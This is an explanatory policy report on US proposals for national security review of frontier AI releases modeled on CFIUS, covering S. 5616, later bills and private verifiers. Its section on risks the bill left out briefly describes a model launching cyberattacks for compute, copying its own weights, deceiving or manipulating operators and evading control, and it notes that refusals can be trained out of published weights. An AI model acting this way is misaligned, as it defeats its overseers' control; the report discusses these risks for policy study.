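# National Security Review of Frontier AI Releases, Foreign Compute Deals and Lab Partnerships: Proposals Modeled on CFIUS

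## What is CFIUS, and what would it mean to review AI models the same way?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. The committee can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the President, who alone can block it. A group of senators published a first framework for reviewing powerful AI models in a similar way in 2024, and lawmakers and think tanks have since proposed that the government do so before the models' release. Some proposals extend the idea to deals that place AI computing power abroad, or to partnerships between AI developers and other companies or governments. In 2026 the US government began to review new models before release, although no statute required it.

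CFIUS is an appealing template because it requires several departments with different interests to review one private transaction and give one answer by a deadline. An AI review would need a similar process. It is much less clear that the rest of CFIUS fits, because Congress designed it around a foreign buyer and a change of ownership, and neither is involved when a company publishes its own model.

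### Who sits on the committee, and what it may review

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the committee first operated under executive orders. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, amid worry about Japanese firms buying American defense-related companies, and established the committee itself by statute in 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy the commercial operations of six American ports. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 let the committee review more kinds of deals.

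CFIUS lists nine members on its website: the departments of the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for farm deals. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are non-voting members. For each case, Treasury picks a lead agency to negotiate and police any conditions. Members who disagree with a recommendation must put their alternative in writing.

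The committee may act only on a "covered transaction". The oldest category is any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business, in any industry. In 2018 Congress added smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor also gets access to nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in certain decisions. Some purchases and leases of land near military sites and ports count too. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, her testimony to a congressional commission, Kilcrease (2023) traced the rule on smaller stakes to worry about Chinese venture capital in American startups, which the older control test had not covered.

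Most deals within the committee's reach never come before it. In *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, Heifetz and Grotto (2025) estimate that the committee could review more than 10,000 deals a year but reviews only 300 to 500. It intervenes in a few dozen of those. Most filings are voluntary, and parties file because clearance brings a safe harbor, which means the committee normally cannot reopen the case unless they lied to it or broke their promises. A buyer who never files has no such protection and may have to sell the stake years later.

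### One deal through the clock

Suppose a foreign company agrees to buy an American firm that trains AI models, and they file a full notice. Treasury staff check the filing before the review period begins. If the parties have conceded that the deal is a covered transaction, the staff must accept the notice or comment on it within ten business days. According to the Treasury Department's guidance to filers, Day 1 of the review comes once the notice is complete, the fee is paid and every member agency has a copy.

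By day 30, the Director of National Intelligence must give the committee an analysis of any threat the deal poses. Meanwhile, the agencies send questions, and the companies have three business days to answer each request unless Treasury grants more time. The review ends by day 45, when the committee may clear the deal. If it sees an unresolved threat, or if the lead agency asks for more time and the committee agrees, it opens an investigation. Purchases by foreign governments normally go to an investigation as well. An investigation can last up to 45 days, to day 90, and Treasury can extend it once, by 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee then refers the case to the President, the President has 15 days to announce a decision. The whole process can take up to 105 days, or 120 with the extension.

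A CFIUS case can take longer than the statutory 105 days. The count stops during a government shutdown, and the parties can withdraw their notice with the committee's permission and file again.

Parties may take a shorter route by submitting a declaration, a form of about five pages, and the committee must respond within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. In the last case, they can file a notice or proceed without clearance and risk a later review.

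If the committee finds a risk that no other law deals with adequately, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions under which the deal may go ahead. Heifetz and Grotto cite limits on foreign access to data and a government veto over significant corporate decisions, as in Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. The committee may accept a condition only if it concludes that this would resolve the security concern, and it must consider whether anyone can verify and monitor compliance. A lead agency then keeps a monitoring plan, and the committee can reopen the case if a breach is serious enough.

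Presidents rarely block deals. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from about 2024 by the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Presidents had blocked six deals since 2012, three of them for companies that made chips or chip-making equipment. No court may review the President's decision to block a deal.

### Closing before the answer comes

Companies can often complete a deal while the committee reviews it, because they have no general duty to wait when filing is voluntary. But the government may later unwind the deal, and the committee can suspend a pending deal for as long as its review or investigation lasts.

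A few deals require a filing. They either give a foreign government a substantial interest in a sensitive US business or involve critical technology that the US company would need a license to export to the investor. The eCFR regulation *Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file at least 30 days before completion. They may close sooner if the committee clears the deal in writing or says it cannot reach a decision based on the declaration. If they withdraw the filing or the committee rejects it, they must wait 30 days after refiling unless Treasury's staff chairperson approves an earlier date.

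The parties also can't avoid the deadline by splitting the deal. The eCFR's *Completion date* defines completion as the first transfer of any ownership interest, even a contingent one. In Treasury's example, a company acquires 25 percent of another on July 1 and defers its control rights until after the review, but the last day to file is still June 1.

The regulation does not impose a full standstill, which would require the parties to wait until the review ends. Under the regulation's text, companies that file a full notice instead of a declaration could close the deal a month after filing, while the review is still running, and the committee would have to use its suspension power to stop them. Few buyers would want to own a company on those terms, but a law that held back every new AI model until the government answered would still be stricter than the CFIUS rules it copied.

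That might be the right choice, because nobody can recall a file from everyone who has copied it, whereas a judge can order a foreign buyer to sell its shares while the American company keeps operating.

### Weights, access and release

The file holds the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions, that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help, which is why a thief would want them and why they matter so much to any reviewer.

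A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. With hosted access, users send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and modify them, including by training away the safeguards, and the developer cannot shut those copies down.

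It also knows little about who is using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that use of open-weight models from China was already widespread across the American economy and often hard to track. The chairmen compared the models with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers kept buying after Congress issued a warning in 2012. Removing that equipment took years and billions of dollars. A review that applied only to American developers would not cover these models.

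In this report, "release" means the first time a model becomes available outside its developer, whether through hosted access or as weights. "Deployment" means the model's continued operation after that, including later updates. Bills define these terms differently, which affects what gets reviewed. For example, a developer might offer a model through its servers in March and publish the weights in September. Publishing the weights is irreversible, but a law that reviewed a model only when it first became available would not cover that step.

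### A release, a compute deal and a lab partnership

People who call for "a CFIUS for AI" can mean quite different things. Some want the government to review the release of a frontier model, that is, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. That review would consider what the model would let people do, and it might involve only one company, the developer.

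A compute deal is an agreement to sell, build or rent large amounts of AI computing power, involving a foreign party or site. The main concern is who will control the chips and what they will train or run on them. CFIUS can review foreign investments in the United States, such as a foreign fund buying into an American data center company. Exports of American chips fall under the Commerce Department's export controls instead, and American investment abroad falls under a separate Treasury program. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until December 7, would prohibit some investments in foreign companies that work on listed technologies and require notice of others.

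Lab partnerships are investments, joint ventures and access agreements between an AI developer and another company or a government. The reviewer would ask what the partner gets, such as influence over the developer or a copy of the weights. Current law covers some of these deals. A foreign investor with four percent of an American lab and an observer on its board could face a CFIUS review if the lab makes a critical technology. The statute defines that term largely through export control lists, so the answer depends on whether the lab's technology is listed. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that President Biden named AI as a critical technology in an executive order, and CFIUS now suggests that parties describe any AI research by the American company, even if it is years from a product.

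CFIUS can usually review a deal only if it involves shares. The provisions on smaller stakes define an investment as the acquisition of equity, so a foreign government that signs a contract for access to a model, but takes no stake in the developer, has not made an investment under them. CFIUS also does not review arrangements between two American companies, as long as no foreign person gains rights in either.

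### Why the law does not reach a release

CFIUS can review a transaction only if a foreign person is acquiring control of a US business, a qualifying stake in it, new rights over it, or certain real estate. When an American developer posts a model's weights or opens the model to paying customers, no foreign person acquires any of these. Someone in Shanghai who downloads the weights gains no part of the company, however valuable the weights may be. The statute also has a catch-all for arrangements designed to evade review, but it does not apply here because there was never a reviewable deal to evade.

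Before blocking a transaction, the President must also find credible evidence that a foreign person who would acquire an interest in a US business, or in its assets, might act to impair national security. To review AI models the same way, Congress would therefore have to change the finding required of the President as well as broaden the definition of a covered transaction.

If a Gulf state's investment fund bought into an American lab, the committee could demand a mitigation agreement that keeps the fund away from the model weights. It would have a hard time using that agreement to control the lab's releases, for example by making the lab submit its next model to the government. Conditions must address a risk that arises from the transaction, and the model would be just as dangerous without the fund's investment.

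One provision lets the President give the committee "such other assignments" as the President chooses, so the President could presumably ask the same nine agencies to study new models. But the powers to suspend, impose conditions and block apply only to covered transactions, so a developer could ignore the agencies' advice.

The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar view from the other direction, by reviewing the existing federal powers that might support a licensing system for frontier models. It judged CFIUS unlikely to track or license the models directly, but saw a supporting role for it. In effect, foreign investors already need permission to buy into companies that make AI hardware or train models, which helps keep American capabilities out of the hands of rivals. The Institute did not list CFIUS among the powers relevant to the dissemination of models. Parts of the memo are out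 of date because they discuss an executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025, but the CFIUS analysis still applies because the statute still requires a foreign person to be involved.

Export controls come closer, and the Institute ranked them among the more promising powers. But they generally exempt software that its maker has published without restrictions, so they tend not to cover open-weight releases either. The Institute concluded that a comprehensive system would almost certainly need new legislation.

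### Which parts would carry over

If Congress passed such legislation, the filing process would be the easy part of CFIUS to copy. A developer could submit its test results and security plans and provide early access to the model, and Congress could set any deadline.

The trigger for a review is harder to define for AI models than for foreign takeovers. CFIUS can take jurisdiction over a takeover because the buyer is foreign, without first judging how dangerous the target's technology is. An AI law would need a threshold, perhaps the computing power used in training or a score on a capability test, and setting it would require lawmakers or regulators to decide in advance part of what the review is supposed to determine.

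Reviewing a model release would require a different kind of threat assessment from reviewing a deal. For a deal, the committee weighs the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences for national security, and intelligence agencies may already know a lot about the buyer. For a release, the threat is anyone who might use the model, so a reviewer would have to find out what a stranger could do with it. That takes laboratory testing of the kind done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. Frontier models are a very clear example of an emerging technology whose full uses nobody knows yet, and Kilcrease, who thought CFIUS was working well overall, said it already had more trouble explaining the risks of such technologies.

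Conditions make sense for hosted access because the developer can limit who uses the model and change those limits later, although the model may also change. Once the weights are public, there is nobody to hold to an agreement. Letting the President stop an American company from publishing its own work would also raise a free speech question that blocking a foreign takeover does not. Courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software in the 1990s, and lawyers still dispute whether model weights deserve the same protection.

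| CFIUS element | For a foreign investment | Possible counterpart for a model release | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreign person gains control of a US business, or certain rights in it | A model crosses a threshold of capability or training compute | No obvious match |
| Filing | Full notice or short declaration, mostly voluntary | Test results, security plans and early access to the model | Good |
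| Clock | 45 + 45 + 15 days, or 30 for a declaration | A fixed period before release | Good for a first release, unclear for updates |
| Threat assessment | Intelligence analysis of the threat from the deal | Tests of what the model can do in anyone's hands | No obvious match for the study of a known buyer |
| Conditions | Mitigation agreement that a lead agency monitors | Limits on users and uses, protection of the weights | Fair for hosted access, no obvious match for public weights |
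| Presidential decision | Block, after a finding about a foreign person | Order to delay or bar a release | No obvious match without a new power and a new finding |

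## How would the 2024 Senate proposal for a federal AI review have worked?

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the first congressional plan of this kind, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), in April 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to obtain a federal license before release, and it listed a committee modeled on CFIUS as one of four bodies that could grant the license. In December, the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework. The bill dropped the license and the committee, and instead let one Commerce Department official ban a release after a review or choose not to review the model.

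### Licenses in tiers

Hassan and Romney had led a hearing on the subject in September 2023. According to the transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney said that AI frightened him more than it encouraged him, and mentioned a suggestion that experts try to abuse each new generation of models before its public launch. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organization RAND, made a more detailed proposal in his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He proposed an independent assessment of frontier models, much like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. The government could hold back a model that failed until the developer fixed it. He suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, several times the computation behind any model of the time. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26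 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

The senators used the same threshold, which President Biden had since adopted in an executive order on AI. Their proposal would have covered only models above it that were general-purpose, or that developers intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. They worried that such models could help people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They conceded that a determined person, especially an expert, could already find much of the information online, but they thought the danger would grow once a single tool gathered it for people without training.

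Under the framework, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model, build safeguards into it and protect its weights from theft. They would need the license only to release the model, and the licensing evaluation would cover only the safeguards against those four kinds of weapons.

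*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might license AI, had warned that a license at that last stage might not be enough. Someone could steal the model earlier, and developers often use a model internally or give it to paid testers long before launch. The early notice and the security rules partly addressed these risks, but a developer would not have needed permission to train the model.

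The licenses would have come in tiers. The developer of a low-risk model could get permission to publish the weights, while the developer of a riskier one might get a license for vetted customers only, or for limited public use. The tiers were the proposal's closest equivalent to a CFIUS mitigation agreement, because they would have let the reviewer approve a release with limits instead of only approving or blocking it. They would also have let the government treat the publication of weights more strictly than hosted access.

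### The case for a committee

The senators suggested the committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as the overseer, but did not choose among them. They justified the committee in a single sentence, saying it would draw on experts in particular fields and keep the main agencies in touch with one another, though there are other arguments for it.

Knowledge of these dangers is spread across the government. The Energy Department knows nuclear weapons, health officials know diseases, and the National Security Agency (NSA) knows how foreign governments break into networks. Someone who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work probably cannot judge the malware it writes. With a committee, Congress could use all of these experts without first creating a new agency.

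Some of the knowledge needed to test models is also secret. A tester who asks a model for help with a nuclear weapon has to know which answers are right, and a company can't look that up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *Beyond Corporate Promises* that the government has intelligence and cybersecurity expertise that AI companies could use to manage risks.

The advocacy group ControlAI advises against putting an intelligence agency in charge in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, arguing that legal limits on how such agencies deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American AI companies. ControlAI prefers an independent regulator but accepts a CFIUS-like committee as a possible alternative. On such a committee, the intelligence agencies could share what they know while a civilian department dealt with the company.

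The committee would also give developers a single answer, because departments that want different things from AI would have to settle their disagreements first. Without the committee, a lab might satisfy the Energy Department in May and then hear from Homeland Security in July.

The other options also had problems. Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, told PYMNTS that Commerce and its standards institute were not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress (*Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*). He thought a new agency would add a layer of bureaucracy for the military and the intelligence agencies, and preferred an existing Homeland Security office that works on weapons of mass destruction. A committee would also need a new law, however, and could easily become another layer of bureaucracy.

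A single agency could also satisfy the arguments from expertise and secrecy, because any agency can borrow staff. The senators wanted experts lent to whichever overseer Congress picked. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a single review agency that would borrow people from the NSA and the national laboratories and run its own classified computing facility. A committee adds shared responsibility for the decision, so one department can't ignore the others as easily but can more easily delay it.

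### From a license to a ban

The framework made little progress in the Senate that spring. As Roll Call reported in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the AI road map that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer issued in May mentioned such risks only once. IBM opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead. Romney thought a law was unlikely that year "because we move as slow as molasses."

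The sponsors had invited comments on their framework until May 17, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office. When they introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, Moran credited feedback from the tech industry and the government. The sponsors did not explain in the bill's announcement why they had dropped the license.

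Under S. 5616, a developer who heard nothing from the government could release its model, whereas a licensing system would require approval first. The sponsors advertised a "presumption of approval" in their press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. The bill does not contain that phrase, and it creates a presumption only in the sense that the government must issue a prohibition to stop a release.

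### Which models it covered

S. 5616 defined a covered frontier model as one that met three conditions. Its developer had to have used more than 10^26 operations to train it. It had to be general-purpose, or designed for outputs related to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be accessible to users in the United States.

The bill applied regardless of the developer's nationality. A Chinese company that offered such a model to Americans would have had the same duties as an American lab, although the Justice Department would have struggled to enforce them in China. An American lab that sold a model only to a foreign government might have avoided these duties, since the model would arguably not be accessible to users in the United States.

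The office could not change the threshold itself. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes at least every two years, and Congress would have to pass them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had warned the senators in its comments on the framework that the regulator needed to be able to adjust the threshold quickly. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, an eighth of the threshold.

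The bill also added radiological threats, such as dirty bombs, to the framework's four risk areas. It still required chip sellers and cloud providers to check on foreign customers, and it required owners of the largest data centers to report the centers' locations. The cutoff for reporting was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a center at that cutoff could perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

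### The developer's test and the government's answer

A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have run the reviews, under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. Within a year of the bill's passage, the office would have designed an evaluation, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", for developers to run on their own models.

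The test would have measured how much a model added to a person's ability to create one of the listed threats, compared with a baseline of what the person could do without access to a covered frontier model. Because the baseline excluded covered models, developers could not have excused a dangerous capability by pointing to a rival's covered model that already had it. The baseline did include smaller models, so as those improved, it would have risen and a new frontier model would have appeared to add less danger.

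The developer would send the office its results and a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The Under Secretary "may" then begin a review, in which the office would grade the results against a standard rubric, decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks, and check that it had followed the other rules. The Under Secretary could demand any additional materials the office needed.

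MIRI had asked for outside audits, so that labs would not be "grading their own homework". Under S. 5616, the government would judge the evidence, but the developers would still produce it. The bill did not expressly give the office a right to test the model. The Under Secretary could perhaps have demanded access as one of the "additional materials", and a careful official would surely have tried to.

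The office would have had to finish the review within 90 days of accepting the notice and tell the developer the result within another five days. The bill set no deadline for accepting a notice, such as the ten business days that can apply at CFIUS, and attached no consequence to a late review. An official who needed more time might have delayed acceptance or missed the review deadline, and the bill gave the developer no obvious remedy.

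If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce a listed risk to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The Under Secretary would have to explain the decision and could add technical advice. The bill had no equivalent of the framework's tiers. Its definition of "deploy" covered both selling access and publishing weights, and it did not expressly let the Under Secretary permit one and forbid the other. A developer could have offered to serve only vetted customers, and the Under Secretary might well have accepted, but the bill did not provide for a binding agreement or for anyone to monitor it.

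Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The Under Secretary could have imposed a fine of up to $1 million a day for any violation of the bill, including a failure to give notice.

### Could a developer release the model during the review?

The bill would apparently have let a developer release a model before the review was finished. It barred developers from deploying a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, and it required a test and a notice from anyone "seeking to deploy" a model, but no clause required the developer to wait for the Under Secretary's decision. A lab could have published a model's weights the day after filing its notice, and the prison term would not have applied because there was no prohibition yet.

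Under section 8(e), the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation for the duties in section 8, including the duty to give notice. A rule requiring developers to give notice at least 95 days before release would have worked much like a standstill, but the Secretary did not have to write one. The Under Secretary, who had to issue regulations to carry out the reviews, might have tried to include a waiting period in them, although a developer could have argued in court that Congress never authorized it.

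The sponsors probably expected developers to wait, since they titled the provision "Pre-Deployment review", and most companies would not want to launch a product that the government might ban three months later. But the bill in effect let developers go ahead early, as most buyers can under CFIUS. That might not matter much for a hosted model, but a ban on day 90 would be useless against an open-weight model, because the government could not unwind the release once the weights were public.

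The proposal also did not clearly let the office start a review on its own. The office's authority to open one began when it received a notice, whereas CFIUS can examine a deal that nobody filed. If a developer did not file a notice, the government could fine it, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law. But a prohibition had to follow a review, so without a notice the government could not prohibit anything or seek a prison term for violating a prohibition.

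### A model prohibited, then reviewed again

Suppose the bill had become law. A lab notifies the office of a new model on March 1, and the office accepts the notice the same day. The office takes all the time the bill allows, decides that the model gives too much help with malware, and prohibits deployment. The lab waits for each answer. It needs 25 days to improve its safeguards, then asks for a re-review, which the office must grant and prioritize.

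| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The office accepts the notice and begins its review |
| 90 | May 30 | The office finishes the review |
| 95 | June 4 | The office notifies the lab that it may not deploy the model |
| 120 | June 29 | The lab requests a re-review and submits new materials |
| 210 | September 27 | The office finishes the re-review |
| 215 | October 2 | The office notifies the lab of the result |

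If the office still says no, the lab can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide. If the lab appealed on October 2, the Secretary would have to decide by December 31, ten months after the first notice. The lab could also skip the re-review and appeal on June 4, which would move the deadline up to September 2. Appealing directly would make sense if the lab thought the office had misjudged the model, and a re-review would make more sense if the lab had changed the model.

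The appeal would have gone to the Under Secretary's superior, so it might not have reassured a company that distrusted the department. Unlike the CFIUS statute, S. 5616 did not exempt the final decision from court review, so a developer could presumably have challenged a prohibition under the general law on agency decisions.

### What was left of CFIUS

The sponsors still described the evaluations as "similar to CFIUS" in their press release. The bill left out the committee but kept CFIUS's notice, deadline and power to stop a private transaction on national security grounds.

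The proposal named eight agencies for the office to work with: the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the NSA. Several of these belong to the same department, such as the bureau and the standards institute, which are both part of Commerce. The proposal left out the Treasury, Justice and State departments, which all sit on CFIUS, but the President could add agencies.

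Each of the eight agencies would have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. That would have brought in much of the expertise that a committee would offer, and someone on loan from the NSA could have helped with classified material. But the Under Secretary would have coordinated with the agencies on reviews only "as the Under Secretary determines appropriate", and they would have had no vote. The bill did not require anyone to record a disagreement, as CFIUS members must, or to send a disputed case to the President. The Under Secretary could have cleared a model over the NSA's objections, or prohibited one that the Energy Department considered harmless.

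This arrangement had some advantages, since a developer would know who had made the decision and no other department could block it. But if copying CFIUS was meant to make departments with different interests agree, S. 5616 did not do that. It was much closer to the framework's Commerce option, though with borrowed staff.

### Risks the bill left out

MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step", but its main objection was that the framework covered only what people might do with a model. It wanted the senators to add loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Such a model might launch a cyberattack to get more computing resources, copy its own weights to another machine or manipulate its operators. This could happen during training or internal testing, so MIRI wanted evaluations throughout development as well as before release. It admitted that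 these would be harder than tests for misuse, because testers would have to discover everything a model could do, not just what a person could get out of it.

The sponsors did not take this advice. The bill even prohibited the Under Secretary from requiring developers to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks in the evaluation. A model that hacked other computers without being told to might have counted as a cyber risk, but one that deceived its operators would not have. The office's only duty on unforeseen risks would have been to study them and report to Congress every two years.

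A short list limits officials' power. For instance, an Under Secretary could not have lawfully banned a model because of the political opinions in its output. But Congress could have added loss of control to the list without letting officials ban models for reasons like that. Because the proposal left it out, the office could have cleared a model without asking whether its developer could control it.

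Some supporters overstated what the bill covered. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that it would protect against misuse and "misalignment", in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The bill's tests would have caught misalignment only where it produced one of the listed threats.

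MIRI also warned that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so reviewers should disregard refusals when a developer plans to publish the weights. S. 5616 called for "sufficient safeguards" for both hosted access and open-weight releases. The office could have included MIRI's advice in its rubric, but the bill did not require it to.

### The end of the bill

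The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strong federal oversight, welcomed the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), praising its 90-day deadline and penalties. It said the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation", but did not estimate the effect on innovation. It also acknowledged that the sponsors had introduced the bill too late for that Congress to pass it.

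The Senate sent S. 5616 to its commerce committee, and AIP's bill tracker (2024) lists no action after its introduction. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate. In July 2026, Rasser was still urging Congress to create a review agency by law.

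## Which other reviewers have been proposed since?

Since S. 5616 expired, people who want the government to review frontier models have mostly proposed a single agency or government-licensed private auditors. Hardly anyone has proposed a full committee like CFIUS. The proposals differ most in what happens after a model is tested. Some would let the reviewer only report its findings, others would let it stop a release, and a few would make every developer wait for permission. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

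### Tests that no model can fail

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It made the Energy Department the tester and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy a covered model without joining the department's testing program and handing over what it asked for, which could include the weights. Anyone who deployed without joining would owe at least $1 million a day. A developer that met these conditions could deploy whatever the tests found, because the bill set no standard that a model had to meet. The bill left the department to send Congress a plan for a permanent system.

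OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes a different tester with equally little power over the release decision. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, covering what they could do and how well their safeguards worked. CAISI could recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to release the model, and would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

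So a release would have to wait for the test or the deadline, but it would not need approval. The test could still influence developers, because a bad report on launch day would frighten customers and investors. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not had a recognized evaluation. But publicity would put little pressure on a developer with few customers to lose, and it would not deter a user who wants the dangerous capability, since the report would show which model has it.

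OpenAI had an obvious interest in a reviewer that could not refuse approval. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) noted that OpenAI published the blueprint in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI also asked Congress to adopt the main requirements of the state AI safety laws nationally and then override those laws.

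### Private verifiers

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written existing federal AI programs into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The draft ran to nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). In July the sponsors replaced it with the 74-page *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

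Both texts relied on independent verification organizations, which are government-licensed private auditors that check an AI developer's safety claims. The idea was proposed because outsiders lack reliable ways to tell whether those claims are accurate, as Brundage et al. (2026) argued in a paper on auditing AI developers.

The FRONTIER Act sorted developers by size:

1. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.
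2. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had.
3. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier.

The annual auditor would check whether a company had kept its own promises, while the verifier would judge whether those promises were good enough. Jay Obernolte's office published a defense of the tiers, saying they would spare smaller companies red tape. Under the tiers, a small company with a very dangerous model would also have had no verifier.

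The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which is the direction that mattered in MIRI's warning of 2024.

The verifier would have had to decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which the bill defined as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk was a foreseeable and material risk that the model would help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The listed incidents included weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control, which MIRI had failed to get into S. 5616. The verifier would have faced hard questions, such as how many cured diseases make up for a one percent chance of a pandemic. The Under Secretary in S. 5616 would not have had to make that kind of judgment, and it is strange to ask it of a company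 that the developer has hired.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and their work would cover models that a developer used only internally. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report before officials saw it. If new evidence undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplement.

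Fathom, which backs the idea, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market in verification. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) set out the main argument for private verifiers, which is that they could be less burdensome than a government agency and harder for the White House to pressure. Sexton also warned that the labs would pay the verifiers, who might become rubber stamps, and that a private company would find it harder than an agency to get classified information.

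The bill dealt with some of this. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The main threat to a verifier would therefore be losing its license, which is credible only if the government could realistically revoke it. If the country had only two or three verifiers, revoking one license might leave a major lab without anyone to check it.

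No such market exists now. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that the government must therefore do the checking itself at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops. The July bill reversed that order. If it had become law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by June 30, and the largest developers would have had a year from the first license to hire a verifier. Even if the rules and the first license had both come out that day, a developer could have waited until June 30, 2028, and the bill assigned nobody to do the verifier's job in the meantime.

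It also did little to set up the office that would implement it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, made this complaint, and the Act's text supports it. The list of definitions describes the Under Secretary, who would write the rules and license the verifiers, as an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. No section gave that official a staff, or any money beyond fees to run a register of developers.

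### From a warning to an emergency order

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours would start only once the verifier reached that conclusion, which could still take months.

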